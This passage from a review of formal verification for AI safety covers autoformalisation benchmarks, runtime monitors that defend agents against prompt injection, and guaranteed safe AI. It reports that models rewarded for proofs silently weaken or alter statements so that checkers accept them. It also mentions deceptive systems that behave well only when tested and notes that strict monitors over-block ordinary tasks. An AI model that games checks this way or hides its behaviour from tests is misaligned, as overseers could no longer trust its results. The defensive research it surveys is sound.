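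*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) raises another objection, using an invented example with three options for treating tuberculosis. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, but at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than untreated. Anyone who switches whenever a change helps at least as many patients as it harms can therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. This rule ignores how much each patient gains or loses, whereas Richens and colleagues' formula includes the size of each loss. If the six possible outcomes are scored from 1 to 6, expected gains and losses cancel for every switch, so this particular cycle disappears.

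Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average outcomes. This method always gives a consistent ranking and needs only data that a trial can supply. But it treats drugs 1 and 2 as equally good, which is the mistake Richens and colleagues set out to correct.

People also disagree about what is harmful before anyone tries to formalise it. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people judged how harmful various requests to an AI were. Their disagreements were systematic and depended partly on their education and their experience of toxic behaviour. A single formula for harm would therefore contradict some people's judgments.

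One way around the problem is to let the designer define harm. The safety theorems in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) limit how much releasing an AI's prediction can raise the probability of a harmful event H specified by the designer. This turns "do no harm" into a version of avoiding dangerous states, which makes a proof possible, but the proof covers only the harms in H. The theorems also compare releasing a prediction with withholding it, on the assumption that withholding is the cautious choice, but withholding an answer about a medical emergency could be dangerous.

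### How well AI writes specifications

In autoformalisation, an AI translates informal statements or existing code into formal language. AI systems have become very good at producing text that a proof assistant can process, but this text may not mean what it should. Researchers have used several methods to measure whether it does.

SysMoBench tests whether AI can model existing code. According to SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, the benchmark's developers gave language models the source code of 11 systems and asked for descriptions in TLA+, a formal language for systems whose parts run at the same time. Engineers call these descriptions specifications, though here they model existing systems. To measure how well a description matched the code, the developers recorded the real system's state before and after individual actions and checked whether the description allowed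 the same change.

The leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on matching the code and 41% on satisfying key properties. They often described the textbook version of a system. In ZooKeeper, which helps groups of servers coordinate, a server's new vote replaces its old one. Claude Sonnet's description kept both, so it could count votes that the real system had discarded, and a proof about that description would be weak evidence of how ZooKeeper behaves.

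The developers have since built a specialised agent, Specula, that gets full marks for both on the current tasks. That is rapid progress, but the same team built the test and the agent, and the recordings cover only the parts of the code that ran.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. A translation passed if Lean could process it and two AI judges each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. Lean processed 87.2% of the translations, but only 57.7% passed. In an earlier version of the study, which Tolmach and Klaus cite, the figures were 89.5% and 60.5%. Human reviewers checked all 67 translations that Lean had processed but the judges had rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

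*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example of how small such errors can be. A well-known theorem states that a continuous function on a suitable set has a maximum, meaning that there is a point x such that, for every point y, f(y) ≤ f(x). Swapping "there is a point x" and "for every point y" gives the statement that for every point y, there is a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean accepts both statements, but a proof of the second is no evidence for the first.

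Newer models do much better. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, one AI judge accepted 83% of the translations from each. A closer review by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which was reviewing some of its own translations, found real errors in only 4 of the 54 rejected translations. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training. *Paper2Lean* (2026), which translated research papers in mathematics, gives stronger evidence because experts checked the results. They judged 473 of 494 items (95.7%) faithful. All 494 had passed Lean's checks, including the 21 that were not faithful.

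Theorems are easier to translate into formal language than most software requirements because mathematicians state them carefully. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. For each problem, an AI agent had to specify the valid inputs and correct outputs in Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. The researchers then ran each specification on hidden examples of valid and invalid inputs and of right and wrong outputs. Many of the examples came from contestants who had tried to break one another's programs.

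They illustrate the possible errors with binary search, where the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if it is absent. A specification can go wrong in four ways:

- It rejects valid inputs, for example by forbidding repeated numbers.
- It accepts invalid inputs, such as unsorted lists.
- It rejects correct outputs, for example by leaving out −1.
- It accepts wrong outputs, such as the position of a later copy of the number.

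The last error would let a verifier approve a faulty program. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every example for 77.8% of the problems. Two other leading models scored 51.1% and 57.8%, and three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

Writing a correct program turned out to be easier for GPT-5.3 Codex than specifying what the program should do. Of the problems for which it had written a wrong specification, 187 could also be used to test its programming, and it solved 153 of them. When the model judged 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49.

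### Why an AI rewarded for proofs may weaken the statement

All these tests used correct statements or real code. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the original contains a mistake, which matters if people want to use formal proof to catch errors in an AI's reasoning. They took 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematics problems and made an altered copy of each that was meant to be false. Eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and another AI tried to prove or refute the translations. If it could prove the translation of a false step, the translator had probably corrected the mistake without saying so.

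One altered step was "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51", which is false because 3^(x+2) = 3² · 3^x = 9 · 5 = 45. Kimina, a specialised translation model, produced a Lean statement with the same two equations but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number x satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption can never hold and Lean accepts a vacuous proof of the false conclusion. For the original step, with 45, Kimina had correctly made x a real number.

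All four specialised models often corrected mistakes in this way. Goedel, which translated correct steps best of the four, also did so most often overall. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less. The test gives only a lower bound on errors because it misses translations that are true when they should be but mean something else.

*LeanSide* (2026) reports a similar pattern with students' proofs. Experts judged that the system misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In some cases, a student had multiplied matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejects such a product, so the system corrected the student's mistake to produce a statement Lean would accept, despite instructions to preserve the mistake.

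We should expect this from a system rewarded for finished proofs, because weaker statements are easier to prove. Suppose people want a proof of S, and W is a weaker statement that follows from S. Anyone who can prove S can also prove W, but not the other way round. If a model chooses the statement and is rewarded whenever the checker accepts a proof, weaker statements will earn the reward more often. Training will then make the model more likely to write them, even if it has no intent to deceive. Adding assumptions also makes a statement easier to prove, and an impossible assumption makes any statement provable.

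At the extreme, *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a verifier for the programming language Java accepts the specification "ensures true", which every program meets. Feedback from a checker can also lead a model to produce bad translations that pass, even without any training. With no tools, GPT-5.2 got 54 of Zhang and colleagues' 227 statements through Lean, and the judges rejected 9 of these. With Lean's error messages, it got 203 through and the judges rejected 76, so the feedback produced many more good translations but also many more bad ones that passed Lean.

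Cornish and colleagues think training explains the specialised models' behaviour, though they did not test this by training a model differently. Outright contradictions may also be fairly rare in practice, and they are easier to spot than a specification that is merely too weak. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found contradictions in only a small fraction of AI-written specifications for a program verifier.

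The safest response is to settle the statement before the AI starts on the proof, as Anthropic and Theorem did by generating their theorems automatically, though somebody still has to get the statement right.

### Checking a specification

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can finally judge whether a specification is right, so tools should use the user's answers as fully as possible. For example, a user who asks to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that repeats. The TiCoder system generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which they give different outputs, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. Each answer eliminates some candidates and becomes part of the specification.

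In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder used a few simple questions to raise the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small, however, and used short, self-contained functions. TiCoder's questions also depend on differences between the candidate programs, so they can't reveal a wrong assumption that every candidate shares.

Engineers can also test a specification by checking that it accepts outputs known to be right and rejects outputs known to be wrong. Lahiri describes an AI-written specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. Automated tests with deliberately altered outputs exposed the gap. The corrected specification also requires the result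 to include every element the two lists share.

When testing a specification, the examples it should reject matter most. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, 77% of GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications accepted everything they should, but only 58% also rejected everything they should. Engineers can produce examples to reject by making small changes to a correct program. DeepMind did something similar when it put two old bugs back into Signal's code.

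However, a score based on altered programs can mislead. *Spec-Harness* reports that in one case the empty specification scored 0.09 rather than 0, because the verifier could not complete a routine check on one altered program. A flawed specification for the same task scored 0.36 and a precise one 0.94. The score ranked them correctly but did not show what to fix. More fundamentally, such tests catch only the kinds of mistake that a person or program has included in them.

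Independent specifications can catch other errors. Two people or AI systems separately write a specification from the same requirements, and a prover tries to show that the two are equivalent. If it fails, the cause may be an error, an ambiguity, or a prover that was too weak. When Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of accepted translations, software proved 113 equivalent and could not settle the other 70. Even equivalent specifications may both be wrong, because different language models tend to make the same mistakes.

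The specification should also be independent of the program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave language models incorrect programs along with the requirements. The models wrote a well-formed specification consistent with the requirements for only about a quarter of these programs. When the verifier wrongly approved a program, it was usually because the model had copied the program's error into the specification.

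Human review is still necessary, but it is less reliable than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers often disagreed, and Lean confirmed two errors that most of them had missed. Reviewers do best with a short specification, a plain-language explanation and examples of what it accepts and rejects. All of that fits on a page for a sorting program, but for an AI system that acts in the world, people would also have to review its definition of danger, which is only partly a technical problem.

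### Who should decide what risk is acceptable

A proof might establish that the probability of a harmful event is below one in a million, but not that this is low enough or that the right events were considered. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument by Google DeepMind that an AI model could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers. According to the review, the argument contains no formal definition of severe harm. Elsewhere, the company says that severe harm excludes events as common as a single self-driving car crash and includes the permanent destruction of humanity, and that it is for society to decide where the line falls between them.

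That is the right principle, because most of the people exposed to the risk are not the company's customers or shareholders. Developers gain from a loose threshold, and engineers have no special authority over how much danger other people should accept. Legislatures and regulators answerable to the public should set the limits, using estimates from developers and independent experts. Until they set those limits, each developer's own threshold applies.

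The decision is also easy to hide in a specification. In the definitions above, it lies in the default utility d, the default action, the set D or the event H, any of which may look like a technical setting. Developers should publish these choices in plain language before work on the proof begins, so that people who cannot read the mathematics can object to them.

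## Can formal checks stop an AI agent's unsafe actions as it runs?

Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will always follow a specification, even a good one. But a separate program can check each of the AI's actions before it takes effect, and then only the checking has to be proved correct. This works well when the program can recognise the danger from the action and what led up to it, as when an agent is about to send a secret file outside a company's network. It fails when the harm depends on what a text means. Strict checks have also kept agents from finishing many of their ordinary tasks.

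### Why the check can be simpler than the agent

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up. Such a system needs a model of how the aircraft moves and where the ground is. It can work without a model of how the pilot makes decisions, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*.

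The same holds when the pilot is a program. Proving the check correct does not get harder as the program grows more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat the proof when they replace the program. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the program itself.

Control engineers have used this idea since the 1990s in the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a capable but unverified controller, a simple backup controller that guarantees safety, and a monitor that switches to the backup when the capable controller's next action might be unsafe. Once the system is stable again, the monitor can switch back. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a later variant that uses checks during operation instead of a proof in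 advance that the backup is safe, so even the backup can be a neural network.

### Computing the safe set backwards

A monitor has to step in before an accident becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it is already in an unsafe state because no brakes could stop it in time.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the safe states for agents that learn by trial and error. Their shield sits between the agent and its environment. It either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The computation works backwards from the unsafe states:

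1. Let W contain every state that is not itself unsafe.
2. Remove from W any state in which every available action might lead outside W.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

This process must end because there are finitely many states. Every state left in W has at least one action that leads only to states in W. If the system starts in W and the shield permits only such actions, the system can never reach an unsafe state.

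Suppose a tank can hold 10 units and nothing drains out. A pump adds 2 units per step and runs for one more step after a stop command. A check that looks one step ahead allows the pump to start at level 8, because the next level is 10, which still fits. But even if the controller then sends a stop command, the pump adds another 2 units and the tank overflows.

The backward computation starts by removing the unsafe levels, those above 10, from W. A running pump adds 2 units in the next step whatever the controller does, so the computation also removes every state with the pump running and the level above 8. It removes nothing else, because the controller can stop a pump running at 8 or below in time and can leave a stopped pump off. Starting the pump at level L leads to a running pump at L + 2, which is outside W if L is more than 6, so the shield forbids starting the pump above 6. If the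 pump starts at exactly 6, the level rises to 8 and then, after a stop command, to 10, which is still safe.

Alshiekh and colleagues work through a harder case, a 100-litre tank with a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds. Their shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. They also prove that a shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later action by the agent could reliably prevent.

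The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate. If the small tank's pump actually ran for two further steps, a start at level 6 would end at 12. The number of states also grows quickly with the size of the system, so engineers often approximate the safe set, for example by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the current state or by training a neural network to act as a certificate.

### Rules for an agent's tool calls

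Agents built on language models act by calling tools, such as functions that send an email or run a command. Nobody can list every state of the world they act in. Some researchers hope to build gatekeepers that reason about an action's effects on the wider world, but existing systems mostly apply rules to the tool call and its history. These systems mainly target prompt injection, in which somebody plants an instruction in a document or web page and the agent obeys it.

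In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) write such rules in Datalog, a logical language in which every query about a finite set of facts has a definite answer. One rule blocks any action that sends data outside, depends on untrusted input and carries a secret. Their system, FORGE, records which messages and results may have influenced each action, so the rule still applies when the influence passes through several steps. FORGE guarantees that a forbidden action never runs, provided that it intercepts every relevant action and its record of what happened is accurate.

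Rules like these can help an agent do its job. In FORGE's tests on airline customer service, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. When FORGE blocked an action, it gave a reason, and the agent could try something else. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that simple checks can raise success rates, because they stop an agent from making a forbidden change that it cannot undo.

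Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) went further in *Tether* by proving properties of the rules in Lean. Tether runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It translates what the command did into abstract actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and lets the changes take effect only if the policy permits those actions. The researchers proved seven invariants for permitted action sequences of any length. One is that data labelled secret never enters the agent's working memory if none was there at the start.

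These proofs cover the abstract actions and not the translation, which is ordinary software that the team tested but did not verify. When the team had an AI agent attack the system, the agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they repaired the faults it exposed.

On two benchmarks of programming and system administration, Tether blocked all 344 attacks of the kinds it models. It also interrupted 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model judges each command, caught 91.6% of the attacks and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless runs with its default settings. With Tether's rules added to its instructions, it caught 89.2% and interrupted 3.5%. These results probably overstate Tether's performance, because its developers refined the policy using recorded runs from the same benchmarks.

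### Keeping untrusted data away from decisions

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, prevents planted text from choosing the agent's actions. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, one language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted material but cannot call tools. If the user wants to message Bob, the program might use the second model to find Bob's address in old messages. Text planted in those messages could change the address the model returns, but could not add a step to the program. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and who may read it, so a policy can block a message to an address that came from an untrusted source.

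CaMeL was published without a proof that its tracking is sound. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) provides one for a similar design of its authors' own. They proved in Lean a form of noninterference that allows for the randomness of language models and covers agents that write and run their own code. The proof does not cover what an observer might learn from whether a program finishes. Their agent resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs. The theorem does not guarantee that every attack fails, because a program may explicitly mark an untrusted value as trusted.

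*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which also labels data by source and secrecy but lets the agent plan one step at a time. Agents complete fewer tasks under both designs. The table gives results from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks such as banking and travel booking. The last row, from *SecureClaw* (2026), is only roughly comparable with the others because it is based on a different set of attacks.

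| Protection | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request to the agent | 14.1% | 83.7% | Palumbo and colleagues |
| The same, with FORGE's rules on where data came from | 0.9% | 62.5% | Palumbo and colleagues |
| The same, with the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | Palumbo and colleagues |
| CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% | *SecureClaw* |

Costa and colleagues explain why strict separation prevents an agent from completing some tasks. If a user says "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app", the agent cannot know which tools it needs until it has read the list, and someone else may have written part of the list. FIDES handles some of these cases by hiding untrusted results and revealing only narrow facts from them, such as a date. With the same kind of enforcement, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o.

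CaMeL reduces task success less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran it without any extra policies on a benchmark of industrial maintenance. It lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The reduction may be larger when the work is less predictable. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences of various kinds on tasks that change as the agent works. With every defence that was run on GPT-4o, the agent completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent.

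Peters-Gill and colleagues also show that a group of agents can be insecure even if each one runs CaMeL. Their remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without any protection, so benchmarks like this one can no longer measure how much a defence adds for the best models. A proof would also cover attacks that the benchmark leaves out.

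### Rules written for each task

One fixed policy rarely suits every task, so several systems have an AI write the rules. *VeriGuard* (2025) turns a plain-language security request into a set of formal constraints and a program that checks the agent's actions, then proves that the program meets the constraints before using it. Like any specification, the constraints may not express what the user wanted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that systems typically have a language model translate the request into constraints and do not validate the result.

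Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) report in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* that their AI-written rules covered substantially more of a medical benchmark's written policy than earlier hand-written ones. This comparison doesn't measure how much harm the rules prevent.

CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the agent's whole plan before any tool runs. Suppose the policy says that disconnecting a computer from the network requires approval. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite model, and a model checker searches it for a path that disconnects the computer without approval. If the checker finds one, the AI model that wrote the plan receives a description of the path and can add the missing approval step. The check can also require that something eventually happens, such as every open incident ticket being closed. A monitor that only blocks actions cannot ensure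 this. However, the finite model includes some paths that the real plan would never take, so CaMeLoT may reject safe plans.

### Harm that the rules do not cover

A series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result. If a rule allows any payment of up to $100, a thousand payments can move $100,000, so the rule needs to limit the running total. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent is allowed to upload a harmless status report to an outside website. If it then copies a confidential inventory into the report, Tether labels the report as sensitive and blocks the next upload, even though the command is the same.

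Such rules work only if the system records the right history. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that this matters as much as what the policy language can express. Someone must also have anticipated the harmful combination. A more capable agent cannot break a rule that the software enforces correctly, but it may be better at finding harmful actions that no rule covers.

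A monitor also cannot control actions that bypass it. FORGE covers only the channels its developers have connected to it, while Tether monitors the operating system itself, so it relies on the kernel working correctly. A verified kernel or hypervisor could help by making the monitored channel the agent's only way out, but it could not control what happens after a permitted action leaves the computer. For example, nobody can recall a sent email, and its effect depends on the reader.

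That makes free text especially hard to check. AgentDojo counts some attacks on FORGE as successful even though FORGE blocked every harmful tool call. Without those, the attack success rate against FORGE's own rules falls from 0.9% to 0.2%. The remaining successes involve the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check. A rule can keep a labelled secret out of an answer, but no formal rule can decide in general whether advice is dangerously wrong. Program code poses the same problem, since an agent with permission to edit a file can put a harmful change in it. According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2% of the runs on one of their benchmarks and 22.1% on the other can be judged only by understanding the content. A language model could judge the content and pass the result to the formal rules, but any guarantee would then depend on that model being right.

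Blocking too much is also a problem. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, 100,000 runs would include 100 attacks. At its error rate, Tether would block those and about 4,700 harmless runs, so about 98% of its blocks would be false alarms. Some of those blocks would still be useful, because 50 of the 74 harmless runs that Tether interrupted involved unrequested changes to protected files. A person could decide each case instead, but Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests for confirmation wear people out. *Agenra* (2026), which checks tool calls with a core verified in Lean, can confirm that a reviewer approved an action but cannot check whether the reviewer's judgment was sound.

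Blocking an agent's action is not always safe. The Simplex architecture includes a backup controller because an aircraft cannot stop in the air. An agent that has moved half of a hospital's records to a new system may also do harm by stopping there, so its developers need to specify a safe way to finish or undo the job.

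## How would an AI system with a proved limit on harm work?

Checks on tool calls can block a forbidden command, but they cannot show what a permitted one will do to a power grid or a patient. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for proving a limit on the harm an AI system can do in the outside world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined these proposals. Its co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Tegmark and Omohundro. Engineers have long used the parts of the framework on narrow problems. The main attempt to apply it to infrastructure such as power grids switched to cybersecurity before it had shown a working example.

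Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot give enough assurance about a very capable AI. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. They take civil engineering as the model for what should replace testing. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison is fair where an equally good theory exists, but much of what an AI might affect is not understood as well as the mechanics of bridges.

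### World model, safety specification and verifier

The framework has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier establishes how far the AI system meets the specification, according to the world model.

A gatekeeper then lets the AI's output take effect only if it passes verification. The AI can remain a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof is about what its output would do. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this approach to be easier in many cases than making the AI itself understandable. They point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing well.

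Let π be the AI system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and let m be the world model. The specification assigns them a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the policy causes a blackout. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

Under the definition, the world model must also cover every effect that matters to the specification, and it should overestimate the danger where it is uncertain. The specification should also reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.

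### From no guarantee to the strongest

Each part can be weak or strong, so Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The scale for world models has six levels:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it takes scientists' own models seriously enough |
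| 3 | Causal models, perhaps written with AI's help, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

Level 5 looks like Level 0 but is its opposite. It suits properties that do not depend on the surroundings, such as the correctness of a calculation. A single system can mix levels. Engineers might model a robot's sensors very rigorously and the people around it much less rigorously.

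The scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges' intuitions |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to state |
| 4 | A logical formula that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | A formal specification that AI assembles from parts people have audited |
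| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties that are hard to state |
| 7 | A complete formal statement of everything people might want in every situation |

Level 3 is routine in robotics, where a rule might forbid collisions. At Level 4, a formula might require that no person be in the robot's path, while a neural network classifies what is and isn't a person. The proof would then be only as good as the network's classifications. Level 7 is best read as the end of the scale rather than as a plan, because researchers have not yet agreed on a formal definition even of harm.

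The verifier's scale is the longest:

| Level | Verifier |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Tests that software generates at random from templates |
| 4 | Fuzz testing that adapts to the system's responses |
| 5 | Fuzz testing that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
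| 7 | The same, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on how much remains unchecked at any time |
| 9 | A proved upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues count only Levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. The difference between Levels 7 and 8 matters because nobody can wait forever for a search to finish. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, since people need to trust only the proof checker.

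A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. A Level 9 proof about a Level 1 simulator applies only to the simulator, so it is of little use if the simulator is wrong.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A grid operator with decades of records can estimate how often a generator fails. This is Bayesian uncertainty, in which every possibility has a probability that changes with new evidence. The same operator may know only that a newly built data centre will draw no more electricity than its cable can carry. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, in which people can list the possibilities but have no sound basis for giving them probabilities.

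A world model in this framework has to represent both, so it can return a whole set of probability distributions for what happens next. The guarantee must then hold for each of them. The 2024 version of *Safeguarded AI*, which Dalrymple wrote as the founding thesis of a British research programme, puts it in roughly this form:

for every C in I, P(harm | AI system, C) ≤ p.

Here I is the set of conditions that the model treats as plausible, and p is the highest acceptable probability. The formula accounts for Bayesian uncertainty through the probability P and for Knightian uncertainty through "for every".

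The thesis also gives an example in which the AI must have a probability below 1 in 10,000 of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had not acted. If the AI controlled a hospital's power, the death of a patient who would have died anyway would therefore not count as harm caused by the AI.

### One decision about a power grid

One use discussed in the 2024 thesis is real-time power dispatch, deciding moment by moment which power plants should run. An invented example shows how a gatekeeper would handle one decision.

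An AI controller proposes switching off a gas plant for the next hour to save fuel. The plant can supply 120 megawatts, and without it the grid would have 150 megawatts to spare. The world model includes two dangers. Two other generators supply 100 megawatts each, and based on past records, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any hour, independently of the other. A new data centre might also draw up to 60 megawatts more than expected, and nobody knows how likely that is. The specification allows the action only if its chance of causing a blackout is at most 1 in 10,000.

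If the gas plant stayed on, the grid would have 270 megawatts to spare. The worst case in the model needs 100 + 100 + 60 = 260, so there would be no blackout. Any blackout after the plant is switched off therefore counts against the AI's proposal.

The verifier has two cases to consider:

- If the data centre draws no more than 50 extra megawatts, the grid can survive the loss of one generator. Only the loss of both causes a blackout, with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million.
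- If it draws more than 50, the loss of either generator is enough. The probability is 1 − 0.999², or about 1 in 500.

The limit has to hold however much the data centre draws, so the result that counts is 1 in 500. The gatekeeper blocks the action and returns the case that broke the limit. The AI then proposes keeping the gas plant on at a reduced level, which leaves the grid 170 megawatts to spare, enough to cover the 160 megawatts needed if one generator fails and extra demand is as high as possible. A blackout would now require both generators to fail, which has a probability of 1 in a million. The AI supplies a proof of this, the checker accepts it, and the gatekeeper sends the instruction to the plant.

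A Bayesian model would have needed a probability for the data centre's extra demand. If an engineer had guessed that the data centre draws more than 50 extra megawatts in 1% of hours, the average risk of the original proposal would have been about 1 in 48,000, and the gatekeeper would have allowed it. If that guess was wrong and the data centre always draws that much, the real risk would be nearly 100 times higher. Worst-case reasoning avoids this mistake but makes the system more cautious and therefore more expensive to run.

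The specification also has to state the period that the limit covers. A controller with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a blackout each hour would have about a 58% chance of causing at least one in a year. The figure of 1 in a million also depends on the world model. If both generators get their fuel from the same pipeline, they can fail together, and the proof's conclusion would be wrong even though its arithmetic was correct.

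### Proving in advance or checking in operation

A grid controller may have only seconds to act, and a proof search can take much longer. The 2024 thesis therefore allows the verifier either to prove the limit in advance for everything the controller might do, or to check each action as the controller proposes it, using the black-box variant of the Simplex architecture. If a check fails or takes too long, the backup controller takes over. The previous check has already shown that the backup controller can very probably bring the grid to a safe state.

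Dalrymple and colleagues add two precautions. Monitors should compare sensor readings with the world model's predictions, and hand control to the backup if the two disagree. Operators can also put the AI in charge only for a fixed period, after which it needs a new proof. A proof about the next hour is easier to find than one about the next ten years, and fewer things that the model left out can happen in an hour.

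Most of the labour would go into the model and specification. In the workflow of the 2024 thesis, several AI models draft both from scientific papers, measurements and conversations with experts, and people review every change, as programmers review changes to code. Another AI model searches for the proof. The controller starts as a copy of a large AI model, and training makes it easier to verify. If the verifier finds a situation in which the controller breaks the limit, that situation is added to its training data.

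### Bengio's cautious predictor

Writing a world model by hand may be impossible when the AI deals with an economy or an ecosystem. Bengio proposes that a machine should learn the model and accurately report its uncertainty. Many machine-learning systems make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations because they rely on one explanation of their data. Bengio's system would assign each of many theories T a probability P(T | D) given the data D. It would be non-agentic, meaning that it makes predictions but has no goals and takes no actions. A gatekeeper could use it to estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm.

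Averaging over the theories gives the probability of harm H from an action a:

P(H | a, D) = the sum, over all theories T, of P(T | D) · P(H | a, T).

No term in this sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as the term for the true theory, T*. If T* has a probability of at least w, dividing by w gives a bound on the real risk:

P(H | a, T*) ≤ P(H | a, D) / w.

Suppose a chemical plant's AI proposes to open a valve. One theory, which is 90% likely to be true, predicts no danger. Another, which is 10% likely to be true, predicts a 5% chance of an explosion. The average risk, weighted by those probabilities, is 0.5%, so a gatekeeper with a limit of 1% would allow the action if it used the average. But if the second theory is true, the real risk is 5%. The bound gives the same figure, because it divides the average risk of 0.5% by the theory's probability of 0.1. A cautious gatekeeper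 therefore uses the highest risk predicted by any theory that the evidence has not ruled out. It blocks the action, and engineers can run an experiment to find out which theory is right.

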